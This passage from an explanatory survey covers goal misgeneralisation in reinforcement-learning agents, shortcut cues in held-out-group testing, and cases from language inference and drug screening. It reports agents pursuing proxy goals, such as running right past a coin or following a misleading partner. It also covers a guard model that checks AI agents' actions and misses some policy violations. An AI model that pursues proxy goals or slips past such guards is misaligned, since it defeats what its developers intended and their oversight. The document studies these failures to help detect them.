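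They give two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations.
2. Some proxy goal goes along with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it in the new setting.

A high score on unseen levels is evidence that the first precondition holds. An agent that had memorised its levels would have got stuck when the coin moved, but the agent that passed the test had the skills to run past the coin and reach the end.

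In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term to learning algorithms in general and stress that the problem can occur even when the designers have specified the task correctly. CoinRun is an example. The agent would have been rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it stood, so defining the reward more carefully would not have helped.

### The wall, the coin or the direction

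The agent might have learned to run to the right, or to head for the wall at the end. Or its goal might have been the coin, which it failed to recognise in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues ran several more tests to tell these possibilities apart.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin and used this as a baseline. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the baseline predicts, so the coin apparently had some influence on its behavior, even though the agent usually ran past it.

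The agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses the next move, while the critic estimates the reward still to come and so guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

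They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. In training, both led to the coin, so neither reduced the agent's reward.

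These results also show how hard it is to infer an agent's goal by inspecting its network on familiar levels. Hilton and colleagues had found that their agent's critic used coins, among other objects, to estimate its chance of success. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. The same agent later ignored coins when they had been moved, even though these findings would naturally have suggested that coins were its goal.

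### How much variation does it take?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels (2,000 in a training set of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. One reader of an early version of their chart estimated that the 2% share reduced it by about two-thirds.

Adding a few levels with a moved coin is much more useful in training than in a test that reports only an average. If 2% of the test levels had a moved coin, an agent that ran right and missed all of those coins could still complete about 98% of the levels. The developer would have to score the moved-coin levels separately to notice the failure.

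Agents may learn to pursue the coin even if it doesn't appear throughout the level in training. The companion website to *Goal Misgeneralization* shows videos of agents from a separate run of the experiment. Agents trained with the coin at the very end of the level ran to the end, while those trained with it anywhere in the right-hand 20% learned to collect it wherever it was, including in parts of the level where no coin had ever appeared in training. The website doesn't report success rates for these agents.

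In a less encouraging maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent drawn as a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then repeated the training with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps from size 1 to size 16. The agent got better at finding freely placed cheese as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

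The researchers found the result somewhat surprising because, by then, the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. An agent may not learn from variation even when its training data contains it. Some later proposals address this by choosing training levels more deliberately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, focuses on levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was achievable. Others keep several candidate goals under consideration.

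### Yellow things or lines?

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy is a position or a direction. Langosco and colleagues ruled this out in a second maze by putting the reward, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place, so the agent had to look for it. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. If the designers had meant the agent to collect lines, this was goal misgeneralisation.

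Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether such agents favour colour over shape. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze, where a training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They also removed some differences between the objects that were unrelated to colour or shape. In the original maze, for instance, shrinking the image for the agent had made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time.

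They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colours. An image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel go for a green line, while those relying on the red channel go for the gem. In a test without background textures, agents offered a red line and a green line split roughly evenly between the two. An agent's choice in this test explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. That is a reasonably strong link,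 but it leaves room for other influences, possibly including shape.

The random seed alone could thus decide which goal an agent learned. Of another 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. In a leave-group-out test, models from different folds may therefore have learned different goals even if their scores are identical, and the final model may have learned yet another.

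Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question more systematically. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, and sometimes trained them again with another object. The main analysis covers 108 agents. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

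The agents' choices were far from erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, such that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, although training had not required the agents to rank objects consistently. In these mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Both results come from simple mazes and image-processing networks, so even a modest change of setting can change which feature matters more.

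### Keys, chests and a reliable partner

The proxies described so far, apart from the enlarged cheese region, matched the intended goal perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues built another game, Keys and Chests, to see what happens when the match is imperfect. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using one to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward, so an agent that only collected keys would earn nothing, and training would correct it.

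The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so every key was worth fetching, and an agent that went after keys and opened chests along the way did well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of the keys it already had.

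Training had ruled out the crudest proxy, collecting keys and ignoring chests. It had not ruled out a tendency to collect too many keys, because the ratio of chests to keys never changed. Testing on more held-out mazes with the same ratio would presumably not have revealed this tendency, but testing on a few mazes with plenty of keys would have.

The shared feature can also be another agent's behavior. The website for *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that has to visit spheres in a three-dimensional world in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, the agent had an expert bot as a partner, which always followed the right order and dropped out partway through. The trained agent did about as well as an expert when paired with one. The researchers then paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible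 order. The agent followed this bot too and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

The agent observed its rewards, so in principle it could have noticed that it was collecting penalties. But it had never needed to, because its partner had always been right. No amount of variation in the order of the spheres would have shown a developer whether the agent knew the task or was following its partner.

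### What decides between rules that fit equally well?

Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons a proxy can be easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may use features that are simpler or that suit the learner's built-in tendencies. For example, an agent can run right without being able to recognise a coin. The proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent can make progress on it more often. In Keys and Chests, an agent has more chances to pick up a key than to open a chest. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love.

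*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an informal essay, gives a geometric reason why an agent might learn the simpler of two goals. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a simpler goal fixes fewer of them. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, so a search is more likely to hit the surface. "Go to the end of the level" would correspond to the surface, and "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" to the line.

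The essay includes no test of this. A reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than how much space each solution takes up. Brown and Young's results give this some support. Their agents still valued features of the first object after a second round of training with a different object. When the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the two rounds could significantly change an agent's final preferences. The goal an agent learns from ambiguous levels may therefore depend on what it learned beforehand.

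Researchers have since measured directly which of two equally predictive features a model uses, with text classifiers instead of agents. They chose 37 properties that a passage can have, such as being in Spanish, containing code or making false claims. To compare language with code, they trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, a task that either property solves perfectly. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, for which the two properties imply different answers, it classified them by language.

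They repeated this for 663 pairs of properties, matching each pair up in both possible ways, which makes 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In some the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on the task, and in others they trained only a probe on its activations. To summarise the results, they gave each property a strength $s$, much like a chess rating:

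$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Here $d_{AB}$ measures how strongly the classifier favors property $A$ over property $B$ when they conflict, as an average of log-odds. To test the ratings, the researchers calculated them without a given pair and then predicted which of its two properties the classifier would follow. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The classifier's choice is therefore fairly predictable, even though the training data don't favor either property.

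The language of the text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, all the training passages in the unemotional class were truthful. The classifier still put a flat-toned passage in that class, at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in it was false. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, fine-tuning strengthened the safety-related properties, harmfulness most of all.

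A property's strength also depends on the learner. The rankings for probes and for fine-tuning agree only partly (rank correlation 0.63, where 1 is full agreement). For probes, strength largely reflects how much a property shifts the model's average activations. Telling the model in words which property to use usually helped with fine-tuning but hardly affected the probes. When two properties were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the learner used, much as a new random seed did in the mazes.

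These experiments deserve some caution because AI software carried out most of them. The person who wrote them up thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

The researchers also tried adding a third kind of text to the training data, labelled by the weaker property. For language and code, this could be English code with the same label as Spanish code, leaving Spanish prose for the test. The classifier then labelled the remaining kind of text correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength was above about 12.7, or odds of more than 300,000 to 1 in favour of the stronger property. Most of these failures involved safety-related properties such as lying.

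## How does the choice of groups decide what the test can see?

Developers can usually group the same data in several ways. A feature such as the font on the forged invoices or the coin's position in CoinRun may have the same link to the right answer in every group under one grouping but not under another. A leave-group-out test can reveal a model's reliance on a feature only if that link differs between the groups.

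### One dataset, two groupings

In this invented example, a phone company wants a classifier that flags scam messages. It has 3,200 messages on four topics: parcels, bank accounts, jobs and prizes. Each of four writers wrote 100 scams and 100 genuine messages on every topic. The company can hold out one topic at a time or one writer at a time.

Suppose each writer has a habit that appears only in their scams. Ana uses double exclamation marks, Ben opens with "Dear customer", and the other two have quirks of their own. As in the invoice example, the classifier accepts any message that has none of the cues it learned. If the company holds out parcels, the other topics still contain scams by all four writers, so the classifier learns every habit and scores 100%. If the company holds out Ana, her habit is missing from the training data, so the classifier accepts all her messages and scores 50%.

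A different cue could produce the opposite result. Perhaps the company's instructions suggested a stock phrase for scams on each topic, such as "customs fee" for parcels, and all the writers used it. Or perhaps the instructions asked for a web link in every scam, and no genuine message has one. The table shows the scores when the classifier has only one kind of cue to learn:

| Cue that marks the scams | Hold out a topic | Hold out a writer | Hold out both together |
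|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of each writer | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A stock phrase for each topic | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A web link in every scam | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the company trains on three writers and three topics, then tests on the fourth writer's messages about the fourth topic. This exposes both the habits and the stock phrases but leaves 1,800 messages for training instead of 2,400. No grouping of these messages can expose the web link, because every scam has one.

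### What the usual groups have in common

Developers rarely choose groups with a particular cue in mind. They mostly use an attribute that is already recorded or easy to vary. The right-hand column below lists features that are likely to be the same in every group, though these will differ between datasets.

| Groups drawn by | What usually differs | What often stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Source, such as a hospital or website | Equipment, selection of examples | Labelling rules, later processing of the files |
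| Topic | Vocabulary, subject matter | Writers, instructions, format |
| Time | Whatever has changed so far | The collecting organisation, habits that have yet to change |
| Place | Background, light, local population | Type of sensor, people who label the data |
| Generator settings | Whatever the settings control | Everything else in the program |
| Automatic clustering | Whatever the similarity measure picks up | Cues spread evenly across the clusters |

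The pipeline that built the data is the hardest thing to vary between groups. A project may collect X-rays from five hospitals, then resize them all with one program and label them all with another. Any trace that this processing leaves only on sick patients' X-rays will be present in every group.

Grouping by place and time still helps prevent inflated scores. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) deals with aerial, agricultural and medical images, where images taken close together are often related. Random splits inflate the score by putting related images in both the training and test sets, so the paper's method keeps them strictly apart. It also keeps the mix of classes and content similar in both sets. That makes the scores easier to compare, but the held-out images then differ from the training images in fewer ways.

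### An out-of-domain test within one pipeline

In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Shang, Du and colleagues at AWS AI Labs trained a guard for AI agents. The guard checks each action, such as a bank transfer, against the organisation's policy before the agent carries it out, and can block it. The researchers built their data in Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated software environments.

They grouped these environments, or scenarios, by name, ignoring any number at the end, so "shop 1" and "shop 2" would be in the same group. Their 698 training scenarios formed 298 groups. The in-domain test used 187 other scenarios from 81 of these groups, and the out-of-domain test used 67 scenarios from 62 groups absent from training.

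Training reduced the share of attacks in which the guard let a violation through from 19.63% to 8.22% in-domain and from 17.11% to 7.89% out-of-domain. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new naming groups. But the out-of-domain attacks were no harder for the untrained guard either, which suggests that the two test sets are much alike.

Both test sets use the same ten families of policy, such as spending limits and restricted hours, and the same rule templates. One language model wrote the requests for both, and another proposed the agent's actions and the labels. Shang and colleagues state that the results don't establish generalisation to new types of policy or new deployments, and that different names don't guarantee different fields of application. They checked that no test request appeared word for word in the training data, but note that this doesn't rule out a shared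 writing style.

Their results on data from elsewhere were mixed. On PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark built by other researchers, training left the share of missed violations unchanged at 9.93%. On VIOLA, a benchmark of recorded work by teams of agents, training lowered the share from 27.08% to 18.75%, but the trained guard blocked something in two-thirds of the 18 harmless recordings. The untrained guard had already done so in 61% of them, and with so few recordings, the difference is weak evidence about the effect of training.

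### Falsity exposure and label balance

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that automatically split a dataset into groups and then, like invariant risk minimisation, train a model to find a rule that holds in all of them. The paper sets out two conditions that the groups must meet.

They call the first condition falsity exposure. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $g$ a group, and $h$ anything that one can compute from the spurious features. Then

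$$\text{if } P(Y \mid h, g) \text{ is the same in every group } g, \text{ then } P(Y \mid h) = P(Y)$$

The condition requires that any spurious feature whose relationship to the answer is the same in every group be unrelated to the answer. Suppose that in every topic, half of all messages are scams, but 90% of messages with a web link are scams. The web link is informative and its relationship to the answer is constant, so the topics violate the condition. Chen and colleagues prove that the best rule under these methods will then use the spurious feature alongside the intended ones. This is closely related to the earlier result that the right features can't be identified when these relationships are identical across groups.

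The second condition is label balance, which requires the proportions of the labels to be the same in every group. To see why, suppose that a request for bank details is a genuine sign of a scam, present in 90% of scams and 10% of other messages everywhere. In one group 80% of messages are scams, and in another 20%. By Bayes' rule, a message with this sign is a scam with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 97\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 69\%$$

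The sign works equally well in both groups, but its relation to the answer appears to change, so a method that looks for constant relations would reject it. If we give the rarer label in each group more weight, until scams make up half of both, the probability becomes 90% in each.

Falsity exposure matters directly for leave-group-out tests. Label balance matters when a test scores probabilities, because a model trained on the first group would be overconfident in the second even if it relied only on the genuine sign. Both conditions assume that the intended and spurious features are independent once the label is known, which may not hold in practice.

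### Where an automatic split fails

A common automatic method for forming groups starts with a reference model that relies on spurious features. It puts the examples that fit the model's shortcut into a majority group and the exceptions into a minority group. This works well when there is one simple spurious feature, because that feature predicts the right answer in one group and the wrong answer in the other.

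To show how the method can fail, Chen and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits with two labels and two cues. The digit's colour matched the label 90% of the time, and the position of a small black patch matched it 70% of the time. The majority/minority split follows colour because colour is the stronger cue. Given the label, the patch's position is independent of colour, so it matches the label 70% of the time in both groups, and the split reveals only the colour cue.

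The researchers tested the models on images where neither cue was related to the label. The shape of the digit matched the label only 75% of the time, so 75% was the best score an honest rule could reach. The last two rows of the table use invariant risk minimisation with ideal groups, which the researchers made from the known cues:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on images like the training data | Accuracy with the cues made useless |
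|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.2% | 50.6% |
| Majority and minority | 90.2% | 50.7% |
| Groups that meet both conditions | 72.3% | 70.9% |

The researchers made the groups in the last row by putting together images with the same cue-based prediction, so that within a group the cues gave no further information about the label. They then reweighted the labels. The majority/minority split did better, at 63.9%, when the researchers chose the training settings using images like those in the test, but developers usually don't have such images.

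The two conditions also mattered on real text. In MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the automatic split produced one group with 2.87 examples of the first label per example of the second, and another with 0.17. Models trained on these groups scored 65.4% on a test in which shared words no longer revealed the answer, barely above the 64.9% from ordinary training. Correcting the label balance alone didn't help. Groups designed to meet both conditions raised the score to 69.8%, a useful gain but far from a complete solution.

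### Held-out domains that pretraining already covered

Groups can also share a property that comes from outside the dataset. Most image classifiers now start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. This pretraining may have covered a group that is held out only from the final stage of training.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) examined this using five datasets from DomainBed, a standard suite of leave-group-out tests for image classifiers. The groups (or "domains") in these datasets include photographs, sketches and the sites of wildlife cameras. They started with a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Before training it further, they measured how closely it matched each image with a caption naming the correct class. They discarded the images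 with the lowest scores, many of which were mislabeled, and the few with the highest, which often contained the class name as text. They then divided the rest at a score of 0.21, a threshold they admit is somewhat subjective.

CLIPood, the strongest single method tested, averaged 78.1% accuracy on the original held-out domains. It reached 84.7% on the images that CLIP already matched well, but only 57.1% on the others. The second set is harder even for a model trained on examples from every domain, including the test domain. That comparison model scored 91.0% on the well-matched images and 75.8% on the others, so CLIPood trailed it by 6.3 points on the first set and 18.7 points on the second.

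Much of this difference comes from the wildlife-camera dataset, where CLIPood scored 19.9% on the poorly matched images and the comparison model scored 83.2%. Without that dataset, the pattern remains, but the average gaps shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points.

The original CLIP model scored 79.0% on the well-matched images without any training on the other domains. Ordinary training on those domains lowered the score to 71.1%. A good result on such images is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something general from the training groups. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also found that the domains within standard benchmarks aren't well separated, and suggests that pretraining may have included the same data.

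Good pretraining coverage is a legitimate advantage if it extends to the deployment images. A developer of a classifier for an unusual type of medical scan can't assume that it does.

### Averages within a held-out group

A held-out group sometimes contains examples on which a shortcut fails, but an average score hides those failures. Suppose a cue works for four in five patients in a new hospital. A rule that relies on the cue is right for 95% of those patients and 55% of the rest, so its average is 87%. The intended rule is right for 85% of patients whether or not the cue works. The developer would therefore prefer the rule that relies on the cue, although it does 30 points worse on a fifth of the patients.

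Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in standard benchmarks. Earlier researchers had found that models with higher accuracy on familiar groups usually also have higher accuracy on held-out ones, and many took this as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues tested that conclusion with a method called OODSelect:

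1. Train many different models on the training groups, up to 4,200 per dataset, and measure each one's accuracy on new examples from those groups.
2. Record which models classify each held-out example correctly.
3. Search for a subset of the held-out examples on which the models that do best on familiar data do worst.
4. Check the result with models that played no part in the search.

In one dataset of wildlife photographs, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar cameras and accuracy on a held-out camera was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs, about 16% of those from the held-out camera. For chest X-rays from a held-out hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower ranged from 6% of the held-out data in a dataset of drawings and photographs to about 75% for the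 X-rays.

These subsets are not just collections of difficult images. When the researchers selected the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, while random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The result also held, though it was weaker, when the models used for the search had a different kind of architecture from those used for the check.

However, the search picks examples because they produce a negative correlation, and the final check tests new models on the same images. The search also doesn't identify the spurious feature. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common in the X-ray subset than in the whole set (68% against 61%), but this is only a clue. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) reported that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers,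 said the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. That outcome is possible but not certain, since a correlation of −0.3 is only a modest tendency for models that do better on average to do worse on the subset.

OODSelect needs held-out examples on which the shortcut fails. If every scam in the phone company's data contains a web link, the data has no such examples.

### More groups or more varied groups?

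Adding groups helps only if they bring new variation, which γ measured in the hospital example. In a common version of the coloured-digits task, used in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training group and 80% in the other. These groups resemble the cow pictures from two countries. Ten more groups with agreement between these values would not lower a colour-only rule's worst score below 80%, but a single group with 10% agreement would lower it to 10%.

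In Chen and colleagues' experiments on digits with colours and patches, the way the researchers drew the groups also made far more difference than how many they drew. Their method could divide the same training images into different numbers of groups. When the cues were made useless, accuracy was 67.8% with 6 groups, 67.5% with 9, 61.9% with 15 and 67.5% with 23. The automatic majority/minority split gave 51.0%.

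It is harder to show that variety helps with types of spurious features that are absent from training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied this with two models that answer questions about images. It trained them on examples of some types of spurious correlation and tested them on held-out types. Accuracy on the held-out types rose as the training set covered more types. But accuracy on ordinary images fell, and the paper suggests that the models may have learned new shortcuts. Because the training set stayed the same size, adding types also increased the share of misleading examples, which may explain part of the gain.

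### Listing what the groups share

Designers can group data only by attributes they know about, and they tend to vary the features they already suspect. Shang and colleagues, for example, foresaw that a guard might spot violations just by noticing a forbidden tool, so they made every violation in their tests use a permitted tool. This removed that shortcut, but any shortcut that nobody foresaw would have remained. Automatic grouping has the same problem because it also requires some knowledge of the spurious features, for example through a reference model that relies on them.

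The circularity is only partial, because holding out a hospital can expose any cue that differs between hospitals, including one nobody suspected. But designers still have to choose an attribute along which the cue varies. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that benchmark makers usually choose held-out groups by recorded attributes such as the hospital, without stating which spurious correlations they expect. People may also be unable to name some cues. For instance, AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have so far been unable to see.

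A partial remedy is to write down what all the groups share. A list of shared features would never be complete, but designers can list the steps that produced the data even if they don't know what traces each step left. The phone company might not notice the web links, but it would know that all four writers had followed the same instructions. For the guard, such a list might begin like this:

| Shared by both test sets | What the results therefore leave open |
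|---|---|
| Ten families of policy | Whether the guard can enforce a new type of rule |
| Rule templates | Whether it understands policies that an organisation wrote in its own words |
| One model that writes the requests | Whether it would stop attacks phrased by people or other models |
| Violations visible in a single action | Whether it would notice a violation spread over several actions |

The list shows someone deciding whether to use the guard where the gaps in testing are, but not whether the guard would fail in any of these situations or which of them matters most. The existing data may be enough to narrow one gap, since the researchers could train on nine families of policy and test on the tenth.

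## Where have held-out groups passed on a shared cue in real data?

Researchers have documented two clear cases, one in language processing and one in drug screening, and a less clear one in medical imaging. None of the researchers ran a full leave-group-out test. They trained on some groups and tested on a fixed set of others, which is just as vulnerable to a shared cue. The main studies appeared between 2017 and 2021, and specialists have known about these flaws for years.

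### Sentence pairs from unseen genres

Each example in a natural language inference task pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise can make the hypothesis true (entailment), make it false (contradiction) or leave it open (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI, the dataset called MNLI above, partly to test how well models perform on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its 433,000 sentence pairs come from ten genres. Five, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations, appear in the training data. The other five, including fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission, appear only in the development and test data.

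Their best model, ESIM, scored 72.3% on new examples from the training genres and 72.1% on the unseen genres. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 36%. ESIM's worst genre, at 67.9%, was the magazine *Slate*, which was in the training data. By this test, unseen genres were no harder than familiar ones, although Williams and colleagues expected a gap to appear once models fitted the training genres more closely.

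The premises came from very different sources, but paid workers wrote all the hypotheses in the same way. Each worker read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The instructions came in five versions, slightly adapted to the genre. Three of the five unseen genres used the same version as a training genre.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had habits in how they wrote sentences for each label. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so words like "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. Adding a reason produces a sentence that might be true, so "because" pointed to neutral. Vague words such as "some" and "something" pointed to entailment. Even the most telling words were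 not very frequent, but together they revealed a good deal about the label.

To measure how much, the researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, though the task can't be done as intended without the premises. The classifier still scored 53.9% on the training genres and 52.3% on the unseen ones. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 35.4% and 35.2%. The classifier's advantage was therefore 18.5 points on the training genres and 17.1 on the unseen ones, so over 90% of it carried over.

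They then split the test examples by whether this classifier got them right. DIIN, the strongest full model they tested, scored 76.5% on the unseen genres overall, 86.8% on the examples the classifier got right, and 64.4% on those it got wrong. The lowest figure only approximates a score with the cue removed. Some examples the classifier got right may be easier for legitimate reasons, since a hypothesis with "animal" where the premise has "dog" does follow from it. The examples it got wrong may also contain cues that it missed.

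### Shared words and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied another cue, word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In the MultiNLI training data, they counted 2,158 examples labeled entailment in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, and only 261 such examples with a different label. Because the data cover several genres, they conjectured that the crowdsourcing method, rather than any one genre, caused the shortage of counterexamples.

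They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In half of them, overlap gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" but doesn't entail them. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test data. Its results on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, were very lopsided:

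| How the hypothesis overlaps with the premise | Overlap gives the right answer | Overlap gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, but not as one unbroken run | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

These six figures show that the model answered "entailment" almost every time. Their average, about 55%, would look like guessing on its own.

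HANS sentences are artificial, and people recruited online got only 76% of a sample right, compared with 97% for trained linguists. But the online participants did about equally well on both kinds of example (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone can't explain BERT's pattern.

The training data seem to be largely responsible. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with 30,000 added examples built like those in HANS, about 8% the size of the original training set. BERT then scored 100% in every cell of the table, and its MultiNLI score stayed at 84%. When they withheld some sentence patterns from the added examples, BERT correctly rejected all the withheld pairs that only swapped subject and object, but got none of the withheld passive sentences right.

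### Did the models ignore the premise?

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models given both sentences rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* disputes this inference, because these models may have learned to use both sentences.

The evidence comes from the context-editing experiment described earlier, which included SNLI but not MultiNLI. SNLI is an older dataset made by the same crowdsourcing method. On it, the language model RoBERTa scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. The version given both sentences was right on about 73% of the 300 examples with edited premises. It did worst, at 42%, when the edit turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailed one.

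*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets and reached a more mixed conclusion, that models trained on the full input may still rely on the cue, depending on the task and the data. Both sets of results would fit partial reliance, where models use the premise but a strong cue sometimes misleads them.

The dispute has little effect on the HANS result. Detecting word overlap between the two sentences requires the premise, so a model that relies on the overlap shortcut can still change its prediction when the premise is edited.

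Other datasets had the same problem as MultiNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Gururangan and colleagues released their harder subsets as separate tests. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark on which hypothesis-only models do poorly. Researchers also kept using MultiNLI, sometimes with a second test, as in the 2022 experiments on automatic grouping.

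### Drug screening on unseen proteins

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein. In virtual screening, a program predicts which molecules will bind to a target protein, so that chemists can test the most promising ones first. DUD-E, a widely used dataset for this task, covers 102 target proteins. For each protein, it lists "actives", which bind to it in experiments, and "decoys", which the dataset's makers selected as examples of molecules that don't. The dataset contains 22,886 actives and over a million decoys.

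Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained a neural network on three-dimensional models of molecules placed in the binding sites of ten proteins, then tested it on the other 92 proteins in the dataset. The average AUC on the unseen proteins was 0.80. They then trained a second network the same way but replaced every protein with a single dummy atom. It also scored 0.80, even though whether a molecule binds depends on the protein.

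AutoDock Vina, a standard program that estimates how well a molecule fits a protein, averaged 0.725 across all 102 proteins. A developer choosing by scores on unseen proteins would therefore have preferred a network that had no information about the protein over Vina.

The decoys explain the result. DUD-E's decoys were meant to have physical properties similar to those of the actives, but not to bind. To avoid including molecules that would bind, the selection procedure ranked the candidate decoys for each active by structural similarity to it and discarded the most similar 75%. Because the procedure was the same for every protein, a network could learn what decoys generally look like and recognise them for a protein it had never seen. Some differences were as simple as weight. Chen and colleagues cite another analysis of DUD-E, which found that all the molecules above 500 daltons were actives.

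The researchers found the problem while trying to improve their network with information about water in the binding site. Networks trained and tested on the same protein already scored about 0.98, so the addition made no visible difference, and the researchers began to ask what the networks had learned. When they tested networks trained with the protein on data without it, the AUC changed by only 0.0006 on average. This is direct evidence that those networks ignored the protein. Hypothesis-only scores could not provide such evidence for the language models.

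To remove the cue, the researchers replaced each protein's decoys with actives for other proteins. With these decoys, the networks trained on ten proteins scored 0.54 with the protein and 0.53 without it, close to guessing. Some of the new decoys might actually bind to their new target, which would slightly lower even a perfect model's score, but hardly to this level.

The decoys were not the only shortcut. Molecules that bind to the same protein, or to related ones, often resemble each other. The researchers separated the two effects with networks that saw only molecules and trained on one protein at a time. The table gives the average AUC:

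| Protein in the test | Original decoys | Actives for other proteins as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.98 | 0.93 |
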